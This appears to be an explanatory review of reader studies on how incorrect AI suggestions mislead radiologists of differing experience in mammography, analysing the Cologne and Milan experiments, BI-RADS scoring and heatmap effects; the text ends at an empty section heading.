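# Radiologist experience and susceptibility to incorrect AI suggestions in mammography and chest imaging

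## How wrong advice is tested in mammogram and chest X-ray reading

Many radiologists in breast screening and chest imaging now work with software that assesses each image, and its assessment is sometimes wrong. Researchers study the effect of these errors in reader studies, experiments in which several radiologists read the same set of images under controlled conditions. In one such experiment in Cologne, wrong suggestions misled beginners most but also misled very experienced readers, as Sánchez recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The experiment raised the question of whether long experience protects a reader.

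### What the radiologist decides

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman without symptoms. The reader usually sees two views of each breast and decides whether to return the woman to routine screening or recall her for further tests. In England, two people must read every mammogram under the national guidance *Breast screening* (2024), and a third reader or a panel can settle disagreements. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions*, a study of 401,682 women at 22 English centres, reported recall rates of 7.5 per cent at a first screening and 3.0 per cent at later ones.

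In the United States, every mammography report must also carry a BI-RADS category, and the Netherlands has a similar rule (Kaplan and Aydemir, *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?*, 2026). The American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains BI-RADS, a standard scale. The table follows ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025). The newest edition of BI-RADS did not change categories 0 to 5, so scores from older and newer experiments mean the same thing.

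| Category | Meaning | What happens next | Likelihood of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | More images, or comparison with earlier ones | Not applicable |
| 1 | Negative | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 2 | Benign | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 3 | Probably benign | Follow-up, usually at six months | Above 0%, up to 2% |
| 4 | Suspicious | Tissue sample | Above 2%, below 95% |
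| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | Tissue sample | 95% or more |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Treatment | Not applicable |

A one-category error on this scale does not always affect the woman's care. Writing 2 instead of 1 changes nothing, and 5 instead of 4 still leads to a biopsy, but 3 instead of 4 means she waits six months instead of having a biopsy. An experiment's results can therefore depend on how it scores answers. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, tested 92 radiologists on 15 mammograms and compared the exact category for each breast with the reference answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with residents (doctors in specialist training), counted an answer as correct if it fell in the same management group as the reference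 answer: 1 or 2, 3 alone, or 4 or 5.

Both experiments used only categories 1 to 5, which does not quite match the choices a screening reader has. They left out category 0, which sends a woman for more images. They also included category 3, which Kaplan and Aydemir point out does not belong in screening because a radiologist may assign it only after a full diagnostic work-up.

Reading a chest X-ray is more open-ended than reading a mammogram. The patient usually has a complaint, such as a cough, a fever or an injury, and the radiologist looks for any of a long list of findings, including pneumonia, fluid or air around a lung, and a nodule that may be a tumour. The radiologist writes a report, and no scale like BI-RADS is in general use for chest X-rays. Experimenters therefore have to choose what to score, such as whether the reader spotted a particular finding or named the right diagnosis.

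Two measures describe how well a reader does on either kind of image. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader catches; specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader clears. English screening supplies a convenient example. Of every 1,000 women who attend, about nine have a cancer that screening detects and about three receive a diagnosis before their next appointment, according to *Reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers and cancers following previous assessment*. Sensitivity is then 9 out of 12, or 75 per cent. Suppose the readers recalled 30 women in all, the nine with cancer and 21 without. Of the 988 healthy women they cleared 967, a specificity of about 98 per cent. (The three later cancers are mostly not blunders: in about 80 per cent of such cases the earlier mammogram shows no visible cancer.)

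Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other. A reader who recalled everybody would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. Many experiments report only accuracy, the share of cases a reader gets right, which can hide whether missed findings or false alarms increased.

AI support can improve sensitivity without reducing specificity. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Experiments with wrong advice examine the cases in which the AI errs, which these averages do not show separately.

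### What the computer shows, and when

Three kinds of advice appear in these experiments. Computer-aided detection (CAD), the older software, marks suspicious spots and leaves the reader to judge them. Modern AI systems can mark spots too, but many also score the whole examination. In MASAI, a commercial system rated each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only those rated 10 went to two radiologists, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University reports that the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

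In studies of simulated AI, the experimenters write the advice themselves and present it as the output of an AI system. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues chose a BI-RADS category for each breast, had a senior radiologist draw the heatmaps (coloured overlays of the areas the AI's answer was supposedly based on), and told participants explicitly that a real AI would support them, so that suspicion would not distort their answers. Simulating the AI gives experimenters complete control over its errors. The drawback, as Sánchez observes of such work, is that it measures how readers respond to supposed AI advice, not how any actual product performs.

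The timing of the advice also varies. A reader may see it before looking at the image, alongside the image (concurrent reading), or only after recording a decision, which they can then revise (the "second reader" arrangement). Readers who see the advice early may never form an independent opinion. In the older CAD literature that Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues review, a poorly performing system significantly lowered radiologists' performance when they used it concurrently, and concurrent use reduced both reading time and sensitivity.

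Some experimenters put the advice behind a button and let readers choose whether to open it. Participants in the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues opened it in 84 per cent of tasks. This design resembles practice with optional tools, but it makes the effect of the advice harder to measure. When participants answered correctly without opening the advice, the breasts were mainly clearly normal or clearly abnormal. Comparing opened with unopened cases therefore partly compares hard cases with easy ones.

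### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over one's own reading or other evidence. Sánchez notes that researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical software. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a much-used definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of mistake. A commission error occurs when a person follows a wrong recommendation from the machine, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

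Evidence from outside radiology weakly suggests that omission errors may be the larger problem. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software alerts for unsafe prescriptions, participants missed 28.7 per cent more prescribing errors when the software gave no alert than participants in a control condition without the software. Omission errors outnumbered commission errors overall, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of three conditions, which combined simple tasks with interruptions. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes automation bias as reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

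For mammograms, the two forms can be hard to tell apart. A CAD system that misses a cancer leaves the spot unmarked, but an AI system that misses it may display a low score. A reader who accepts that reassurance has, on a strict reading of the definition, followed a wrong recommendation. The cancer goes undetected in either case, so it is more useful to classify the advice by its likely consequence. A false-positive suggestion flags a case without disease, and a false-negative suggestion gives no warning, or a reassuring score, on a case with disease.

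Readers can also dismiss correct advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. An experiment that contains only wrong advice cannot detect it, because ignoring every suggestion would be the right response.

In the 2026 simulation with residents, the researchers recorded automation bias whenever a participant's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This count presumably includes some mistakes that participants would have made without the AI. Only a comparison with unaided reading can show how much of the agreement the AI caused.

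### Why experimenters plant errors

Real mistakes by a good system are too rare to study in a few hours. At the English rate of about 12 cancers per 1,000 women, software that misses one cancer in five would miss one in roughly every 400 mammograms, and a radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms a year would see about a dozen such misses. Experimenters therefore insert wrong suggestions on purpose, without telling the readers which ones they are. Alternatively, they use a real system on an enriched set, one with far more disease or far more computer errors than everyday practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a commercial AI on a set with one cancer case for every healthy one.

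Planting errors also lets researchers set their direction and size. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues made 8 of their 30 suggestions wrong, four too high and four too low. Six were off by one BI-RADS category and two by two. They included few large errors because these would be rarer in practice and because many might have led participants to ignore the advice altogether. Sánchez treats results from such tests as a sign that readers are susceptible, not as an estimate of the harm in routine screening, where errors are much rarer and decisions affect patients.

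### Who is compared with whom

In a within-reader design, the same radiologists read under each condition, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out. Dang, Chazard and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, had 12 radiologists interpret 314 mammograms in two sessions, one with AI and one without. A four-week wash-out period between the sessions let memory of the images fade. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues allowed six weeks, but their readers always worked without AI first, so any effect of practice or time is mixed with the effect of AI.

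A between-reader design assigns different people to different conditions. Readers can't remember cases from another condition, but the study needs more participants because chance differences between the groups add noise. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues randomly assigned radiologists to groups that differed in how much explanation came with the advice, or in whether an introductory video praised or criticised AI. Every reader received both correct and wrong suggestions, and all saw the same 15 cases in the same order. The wrong suggestions therefore always fell on the same breasts, and if those breasts were harder to score, part of the drop in accuracy was due to the images rather than the advice.

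Studies of experience have to compare different radiologists, because each reader has only one level of experience at the time of the study. Researchers can't randomly assign years of practice, so senior and junior readers may also differ in hospital, case mix or familiarity with software. If a study includes only a few senior radiologists, even hundreds of readings from them are evidence about only those few people.

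### Two meanings of "how much accuracy fell"

A hypothetical reader might score 70 per cent of mammograms correctly unaided, 80 per cent with correct advice and 30 per cent with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers this reader's accuracy by 40 percentage points compared with no advice, and by 50 compared with correct advice. The second figure is larger because it includes, as part of the harm, the loss of the 10 points that correct advice would have added.

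Comparing readings made with and without advice shows whether the reader would have done better without the computer on that case. A study that shows advice on every image has no unaided readings to compare. The prescribing experiment included a control without alerts, so researchers could measure separately that correct alerts cut errors by 58.8 per cent and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6 per cent.

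Measuring a reader's accuracy without advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice makes it possible to estimate how often the computer can be wrong before it does more harm than good. Suppose a reader is 70 per cent accurate alone, 80 per cent with correct advice and 30 per cent with wrong advice. If a share *p* of suggestions is wrong, the reader's average accuracy with advice is 80 − 50*p* per cent, so the computer helps only when fewer than one suggestion in five is wrong. The average is 79 per cent when 1 suggestion in 50 is wrong and about 67 per cent when 8 in 30 are. This calculation assumes that the reader trusts the advice equally at every error rate, which is doubtful, since people who notice many mistakes may stop following it.

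### How studies measure experience

Researchers have measured experience by years in practice, the number of mammograms a person reads per week, training grade and specialty. Years in practice are easy to record, but a radiologist with twenty years' experience may seldom read mammograms. Weekly volume is closer to current skill. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues asked participants for their weekly volume and the date of their last reading. More than half read fewer than 10 mammograms a week and only 26 per cent read more than 20; the highest band in the analysis began above 50. Under English guidance, screening readers must read at least 5,000 cases a year, close to 100 a week, so someone in that top band could still fall short of the minimum.

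Training grade separates residents from qualified specialists. This distinction matters in practice in England, where the screening software ignores a trainee's opinion when it determines the overall result. Specialty separates breast radiologists from general radiologists or, for chest X-rays, radiologists from the emergency and hospital physicians who often look at the image first. Familiarity with CAD or AI is another variable. In the 2023 experiment, 71 per cent of participants had never used either, and one of the senior radiologists involved suspected that those who had might distrust the software after bad experiences with CAD.

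Seniority and reading volume can rank the same people differently. A resident in the middle of a breast rotation may read more mammograms in a week than a senior chest radiologist does in a year, and would count as experienced by volume but not by seniority. A study that finds no effect of weekly volume therefore does not contradict one that finds an effect of seniority.

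## The Cologne mammography experiment: experience as partial protection

The strongest evidence that experience partly protects radiologists from incorrect AI advice comes from the Cologne experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (*Radiology*, May 2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists score 50 mammograms with advice from a simulated AI. When the advice was wrong, radiologists new to mammography chose the correct BI-RADS category in about one case in five, while those who had read mammograms for about eleven years on average did so in slightly under half of cases.

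The German Ministry of Health funded the study. Rezazade Mehrizi, a co-author, also led the 2023 experiment on explanations and introductory videos, which had a similar design. That experiment's analysis grouped readers by how many mammograms they read per week, whereas the Cologne team grouped them by length of experience.

### Who the readers were

Eleven readers were inexperienced, eleven moderately experienced and five very experienced, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal. These labels can mislead because the groups look different depending on how experience is measured. They averaged 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years of experience, presumably in radiology as a whole, according to *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), an article on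 the trade news site AuntMinnie. They averaged 5, 13 and 129.6 months of experience reading mammograms, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

A "moderately experienced" reader had therefore spent more than five years in the profession but only about one year reading mammograms. This group's breast imaging experience was much closer to the beginners' than to the veterans'. No group averaged between one and almost eleven years of mammography experience, so the experiment can't show when in a career any protection begins.

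*Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), from the patient organisation Breastcancer.org, lists the beginners' experience as zero to two months. That can't be the full range, because the group averaged five months. It may describe the middle of the group, with one or two more experienced members raising the average.

### Ten correct suggestions, then forty mixed ones

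The mammograms dated from January 2017 to December 2019. For each one, the reader loaded the images, the program appeared to analyse them, and the screen showed a result with a heatmap that the reader could switch off. Sánchez notes that the readers believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product.

The first ten mammograms formed a training set in which the suggested BI-RADS category was always correct. Sánchez says this set was meant to establish the system's credibility. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the remaining 40 mammograms, so the supposed AI was right on 70 per cent of the test cases and 76 per cent of all 50 mammograms.

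Dratsch and colleagues measured how often readers chose the correct category, how strongly wrong suggestions biased their scores, how accurate they thought the AI was, and how confident they felt in their own scores.

### How far accuracy fell

The table shows the average accuracy that Dratsch and colleagues report for each group. The last two columns are simple arithmetic on their figures.

| Group | Readers | Accuracy under correct advice | Accuracy under wrong advice | Fall | Correct answers in the 12 wrong-advice cases |
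|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points | about 2.4 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points | about 3.0 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points | about 5.5 |

When the AI's advice was correct, the three groups' accuracy differed by at most 2.6 percentage points. When it was wrong, the gap between beginners and very experienced radiologists grew to 25.7 points. Moderately experienced radiologists scored only 5 points higher than beginners, a little over half a case in twelve, so most of the gap was between the moderately and very experienced groups.

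The most experienced radiologists still gave the wrong category in more than half of the cases with wrong advice. The drop in accuracy with wrong advice was statistically significant in every group (P < 0.001 for the two less experienced groups and P = 0.003 for the most experienced). Differences this large would very rarely arise by chance if the correctness of the advice had no effect.

(The counts in the last column may be slightly too high. The published percentages match 24 of 121 readings, 30 of 121 and 25 of 55 exactly, which would mean eleven scored cases per reader, and none of them matches a whole number of readings with twelve. One case may have dropped out of the analysis. With eleven cases the averages would be 2.2, 2.7 and 5.0 correct answers, and the percentages would stay the same.)

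The fall in percentage points is a better measure of how much accuracy each group lost than the effect size, *r*, that Dratsch and colleagues also report. This effect size, which can go up to 1, was 0.93 for the beginners, 0.96 for the moderately experienced and 0.97 for the veterans. It relates a difference to how much that difference varies from reader to reader, and the five veterans performed similarly, so their higher *r* does not mean that they lost the most accuracy. Their accuracy under correct advice had a standard deviation of 4.2 points, against 11.7 for the beginners.

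### Suggestions that were too high

Dratsch and colleagues found that less experienced readers were more likely to follow the AI when it suggested a higher category than the correct one, which amounts to a false alarm. On a "degree of bias" score, which was higher the more a reader followed such suggestions, beginners averaged 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2. The difference between beginners and very experienced readers was clearly significant (P = 0.009), while the difference between beginners and moderately experienced readers was only just significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (P = 0.044).

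The experiment gives only limited evidence that experience protects readers, because the differences by experience that the researchers highlight concern false alarms. A senior radiologist who has seen thousands of harmless shadows may find it easy to overrule a program that marks one as suspicious. Noticing a faint cancer that the program has scored as normal is a different task, because the score gives the reader no reason to look again.

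### What the readers thought of the AI and of themselves

Diagnostic Imaging reports that the beginners rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill in assigning BI-RADS categories at a median of two out of ten. They were also less confident in their scores than either of the other groups. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that this lack of confidence may have made them more likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions.

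The beginners had only a few months of mammography experience, so their low opinion of their own skill was reasonable. They rated the AI too highly for a system that was wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, which suggests that they missed many of its errors. Beginners have little chance of catching a wrong category because they lack the skill to recognize it.

Confidence and experience rose together in this experiment, so it is unclear whether confidence itself protects a reader. If it does, a confident beginner might resist wrong advice and a hesitant veteran might not. But if the protection comes from skill, raising beginners' confidence without improving their reading would only make them reject correct advice more often.

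### How the researchers and the editorial read the result

Dratsch and colleagues concluded that radiologists at all three experience levels are prone to automation bias. In the press release, Dratsch said the team had expected wrong AI advice to influence readers, particularly less experienced ones, but was surprised that it also affected very experienced radiologists. He also thought automation bias was likely in screening, because the work is repetitive and highly standardised.

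The paper describes an ideal in which radiologists take the AI's advice where it is better than their own judgement and ignore it where it is worse. The researchers worry that once readers trust a system, they may "stop critically engaging with the AI results and start mindlessly following them", as quoted in Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*.

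Later accounts of the finding vary in accuracy. The 2024 statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, correctly cites it as evidence that even the most experienced readers showed the bias. Breastcancer.org told its readers that the radiologists' level of experience didn't matter. Accuracy did fall at every level of experience, but the most experienced readers gave more than twice as many correct answers under wrong advice as the beginners did. Health Imaging describes the senior group as having at least 15 years of experience, but 15.2 years was the group's average, so some of its five members probably had less.

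Pascal Baltzer, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, wrote the accompanying editorial. He took the experiment as a warning against introducing AI into breast imaging before radiologists have the training to use it and know how reliable it is. *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* lists his four proposals:

- continuous training for radiologists;
- accountability for their decisions, through performance benchmarks and regular feedback;
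- transparent and properly validated algorithms;
- AI that works in the background as a triage system.

Under the last proposal, described in *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings*, the AI would show its result only when the result is likely to help. Dratsch made related suggestions, such as displaying the probability behind each output and teaching users how the system reaches its answers.

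These ideas are all reasonable, but the Cologne experiment tested none of them. Breastcancer.org goes too far when it says such strategies can eliminate automation bias. Baltzer's triage proposal comes closest to addressing the problem the experiment found, because a reader can't follow a wrong category that isn't shown. But it would also withhold correct advice, and it depends on the system's ability to tell which cases it helps with.

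### The missing unaided readings

Sánchez credits the experiment with strong internal validity because each reader received both correct and wrong advice. His review still classes the finding as a "signal", a label for claims that rest on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. The most serious gap, which Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge, is that the radiologists never read the mammograms without the AI. The fall of 59.9 points among beginners therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help from correct advice.

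In a simple model, a reader adopts the AI's category in a share *f* of cases, whatever the category is, and otherwise relies on personal judgement, which is right in a share *a* of cases. When the AI is right, the reader's accuracy is *f* + (1 − *f*)*a*. When the AI is wrong, it is (1 − *f*)*a*, because every adopted answer is an error. The difference is *f*, so in this model the fall in accuracy equals the share of cases in which the reader took the AI's answer. Dividing the accuracy under wrong advice by 1 − *f* gives *a*, the accuracy the reader would have had alone.

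Applied to the Cologne averages, the model gives these estimates, none of which anyone measured:

| Group | Share of AI answers adopted | Estimated unaided accuracy | Estimated loss from wrong advice | Estimated gain from correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 59.9% | 49% | 30 points | 30 points |
| Moderately experienced | 56.5% | 57% | 32 points | 24 points |
| Very experienced | 36.8% | 72% | 26 points | 10 points |

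On these estimates, wrong advice lowered each group's accuracy by roughly the same amount compared with working alone. The veterans adopted the AI's answer less often, but when they adopted a wrong one, they were more likely to be giving up a correct answer of their own. They remained more accurate than the beginners mainly because they were more accurate without the AI. The groups differed in how much they benefited from correct advice, with beginners gaining three times as much as veterans.

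The model is crude because real readers probably rely on the advice when they are unsure, and following it then lowers their accuracy less. It also assumes that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were as hard to score as the others. A difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the beginners would then have had to be four times as accurate on the other mammograms as on these 12 without any influence from the AI.

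Wrong advice misled readers at every level of experience, but very experienced readers relied less on the advice and stayed more accurate when it was wrong. Because the experiment had no unaided control, it could not establish whether wrong advice harmed very experienced readers less than beginners, relative to how each reads unaided. That has not been shown for mammograms.

A study of a different kind of image gives that stronger claim some support. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced group rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The moderately experienced group went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced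 group stayed at 19. The study had very few readers, and a false alarm about an artery is not a BI-RADS category, but the pattern agrees with the Cologne result on suggestions that were too high.

### Only five very experienced readers

The evidence that experience protects against wrong AI advice comes from five very experienced readers. When the advice was wrong, they averaged 45.5 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points. This gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of plausible averages for the wider population of similar readers, of roughly 34 to 57 per cent. The same calculation gives about 17 to 33 per cent for moderately experienced readers and 10 to 29 per cent for beginners. The interval for the most experienced readers does not overlap with either of the others.

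A single outstanding reader could not have produced the gap either. With five readers and a standard deviation of 9.1, no one can score more than about 16 points above the average. Without such a reader, the other four would still average about 41 per cent, far above the 24.8 per cent of the moderately experienced.

The difference between these groups is probably real, although its size is uncertain. Five readers are too few to separate the effect of years in practice from other differences between senior and junior radiologists. Other experiments have the same weakness. A later one in Milan had six readers, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the Milan researchers advise caution about their own comparison by experience.

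### Exact categories and patient care

Dratsch and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference BI-RADS category exactly. Radiologists often disagree about the exact category even without AI, and Dang and colleagues observed high variability in their own study, especially for category 3. In the Cologne experiment, even when the AI suggested the correct category, every group chose a different one in 18 to 20 per cent of cases. Some of the errors under wrong advice were therefore ordinary disagreements that would have occurred anyway.

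Exact scoring also counts errors that would not have changed a woman's care. If the Cologne team had grouped the categories by management, as *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* did, the readers' accuracy could have risen but not fallen, because every exact match is also a match of groups. How much it rose would depend on how many of the 12 wrong suggestions crossed a boundary between groups.

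The evidence that readers moved towards the AI's category does not depend on this choice of scoring rule. Dang and colleagues tested a real AI and found that readers agreed better with the reference when they had its support, whether the analysis used all five categories or merged them into three. Exact scoring cannot show how many cancers would be missed or how many biopsies would be needless, so 19.8 per cent accuracy among beginners does not mean that they would have mismanaged four in five women.

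### Trust built on ten correct answers

The first ten AI suggestions were all correct, which probably made readers more trusting before the errors began. Hospitals may create similar trust when they introduce a system that is right nearly all the time. In Cologne, however, the errors then came far more often than they would in a clinic, which gave attentive readers a chance to become suspicious. It is unclear from this experiment which effect was larger, so the size of the falls in accuracy should not be applied to a clinic.

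Reading times leave the same question open. RSNA reports that the time per mammogram fell over the course of the experiment among both inexperienced and experienced readers. Readers may have sped up because they had grown used to the program and the task, or because they had begun to check its suggestions less carefully.

The comparison between groups is more reliable, because all of them began with ten correct suggestions. But those ten cases may have affected the groups differently. A veteran could confirm from each mammogram that the AI was right, while a beginner who was unsure of the category could confirm very little and may have trusted the AI mostly because the researchers had presented it as a working product. To measure how much the opening run mattered at each level of experience, researchers would have to give some readers in each group a wrong suggestion among the first ten.

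## The Milan experiment and studies of trainees

Unlike the Cologne experiment, one in Milan included a session without AI, and on some cases it showed the AI's advice only after the reader had made a first decision. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (*European Radiology*, 2026), found that six breast radiologists followed wrong advice about a third of the time. They followed it about half as often when it came with a heatmap. The least experienced readers followed it more than the most experienced, but the difference was about seven decisions.

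### Six readers and three sessions

Two of the six radiologists had low experience, two medium and two high. Between March and June 2024, each read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read unaided first, then with an AI model's advice, and finally with advice plus a heatmap. Half of the mammograms showed cancer.

The researchers took suggestions from a working model and, according to AuntMinnieEurope, moved the suggested category by one step for 60 of the 200 mammograms (30 per cent) without telling the readers. Some of the 140 unaltered suggestions were presumably wrong too, so the real share of wrong suggestions was probably above 30 per cent.

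In each AI session, six readers each read 60 altered mammograms, for a total of 360 readings with planted errors. The researchers report results out of 180 for each order of advice, so the advice apparently came first in half of these readings and second in the other half.

### Advice before and after the reader's own decision

When readers saw the AI's suggestion before making their own assessment, the researchers counted following a wrong category as automation bias. When readers chose the right category first and then moved towards a wrong suggestion, the researchers called it anchoring-related revision bias. The name is a little confusing, because anchoring usually means holding on to the first information one receives, and these readers moved away from their own first impression.

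The table shows the number of altered cases in which readers followed the wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope reports the totals and the percentages for the least and most experienced readers. The counts for those two groups come from the percentages, and the middle row comes from subtracting them from the totals.

| Experience | Advice first | Advice second | Advice first, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
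| Low (2 readers) | 25 of 60 (41.7%) | 23 of 60 (38.3%) | 12 of 60 (20.0%) |
| Medium (2 readers) | 22 of 60 (36.7%) | 21 of 60 (35.0%) | about 10 of 60 |
| High (2 readers) | 18 of 60 (30.0%) | 17 of 60 (28.3%) | about 10 of 60 |
| All six | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |

Deciding before seeing the advice made almost no difference, a change of four decisions in 180. The comparison also makes deciding first look better than it was, because bias was counted differently in the two conditions. When the advice came first, readers counted as biased even if they would have picked the shifted category anyway, but when it came second, they counted only if they gave up a correct answer.

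The percentage seems to include readers whose first answer was wrong, although they could not show the second kind of bias. If the first answers were right 86.2 per cent of the time, which was the readers' unaided accuracy on the mammograms with unaltered advice, then about 155 were correct. Readers changed 61 of these, or 39 per cent, to incorrect answers.

In the opinion article *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane tells trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output and calls this the "cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer. His own experiment gives that advice little support, at least when readers can change their first answer. Reading first also lets a department count how often the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one, provided the software stores the first category. The Milan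 researchers suggest documenting readers' impressions before they see the AI's output.

### Seven decisions between junior and senior readers

When the advice came first, the least experienced pair followed it in 25 of 60 cases and the most experienced pair in 18 of 60, a gap of 11.7 percentage points. If each decision were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that gap would be about −5 to 29 points, so the data are compatible with no difference between the pairs.

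Even that interval is too narrow, because the decisions are not independent. Each pair consists of two people who each read 30 altered cases in this order, so one unusually trusting junior reader or stubborn senior reader could produce the whole gap. When the advice came second, the gap was six decisions in the same direction, but the same four people read those cases, so that result adds little evidence about other radiologists. Combining both orders gives 48 of 120 against 35 of 120, and the interval for the difference still just includes zero.

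The steady decline from low to medium to high experience agrees with the Cologne result, but it is not an equally strong independent confirmation. The experience groups also differ between the studies. All six Milan readers, including the "low" pair, were specialist breast radiologists, while Cologne's beginners had read mammograms for five months on average.

The finding about senior readers is more certain. Two highly experienced breast radiologists followed a wrong suggestion in more than a quarter of cases, whichever order the advice came in.

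### Why heatmaps may have helped

With heatmaps, automation bias fell from 65 to 32 cases of 180, and bias after a first decision fell from 61 to 31. Automation bias fell most among the least experienced readers, from 25 cases to 12. A statistical model that adjusts for other influences gave odds ratios of 0.56 when the advice came first and 0.61 when it came second. An odds ratio of 0.56 would lower the rate of automation bias from 36.1 per cent to about 24 per cent, a reduction of about a third, compared with about a half in the raw counts.

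The heatmaps may have worked because they could contradict the false categories. The researchers made them with Grad-CAM, a method that colours the regions of an image that most influenced a model's output. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers altered the suggested category. If the heatmap still reflected what the model had computed, a reader might see a suggestion of "suspicious" next to a map with no clear focus and doubt the suggestion.

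When a model itself mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour, its heatmap will probably highlight the shadow and so, unlike in Milan, match the category. Heatmaps might then help less than they did in Milan, or make things worse. Explanations did not help in the 2023 experiment with 92 radiologists, where the hand-drawn heatmaps fitted the supposed AI's answers.

Grad-CAM is also not very good at pointing to cancers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of such methods. In one of these studies, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the box that radiologists had drawn around the lesion 41 per cent of the time, compared with 30 and 35 per cent for two related methods. Counting only the cancers that the model had correctly detected barely changed these figures. Maps this inaccurate are unlikely to have shown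 the Milan readers exactly where the AI went wrong. They may instead have made the suggestion look less authoritative, or given the reader a reason to look again.

If heatmaps only made readers more sceptical, readers should also have rejected more good advice. There is no sign of this in the average accuracy on cases with unaltered advice, which was 86.2 per cent unaided and 90.1 per cent with AI and heatmaps. A better test would compare readers using AI with and without heatmaps on those cases, but the published summaries don't give readers' accuracy with AI alone.

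*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022), an older study, gives some support to the idea that readers judge a suggestion by its heatmap. Four radiologists classified cropped images of suspicious lesions as benign or malignant. Their trust in the algorithm depended mostly on how certain its prediction was and whether its heatmap was plausible. An implausible heatmap should therefore reduce trust, which helps when the suggestion is wrong but may lead readers to reject a correct one.

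### The heatmap session always came last

The order of the sessions could also explain the whole improvement. Every reading with a heatmap was in the third session, after the reader had seen the same 200 mammograms twice and had completed one full session in which at least three in ten suggestions were wrong. By then, some readers may have noticed that the AI was unreliable, remembered a difficult case, or become quicker at the task. Statistical adjustment cannot separate these effects from the effect of the heatmap, because no reader used heatmaps in an earlier session.

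Heatmaps might explain the larger improvement among junior readers, but juniors also have the most to learn from practice. The month between sessions will have weakened their memory of individual mammograms, though it would do much less to erase a general suspicion that the AI makes mistakes.

It would have helped if half of the readers had used heatmaps in the second session and plain advice in the third, or if all six had read with plain advice twice, to show how much bias falls through repetition alone. The 2022 study similarly had its four radiologists classify the images twice without AI, six weeks apart, to measure how consistent each of them was.

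Heatmaps probably caused some of the reduction in bias, because bias halved and no one had told the readers which suggestions were wrong. How much they contributed is unknown. The Milan experiment is one of very few tests of whether heatmaps reduce bias, since none of the 14 studies in the 2026 review measured how heatmaps affect radiologists.

Even with heatmaps, roughly one altered case in six misled the readers. The researchers suggest that readers sometimes misinterpret the coloured patterns, give too much weight to the AI's apparent confidence, or take shortcuts under time pressure. In his opinion article, Pesapane is more cautious about heatmaps than his experiment's results might suggest. He tells residents that a heatmap shows which areas the model relied on but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

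### Residents who read descriptions instead of images

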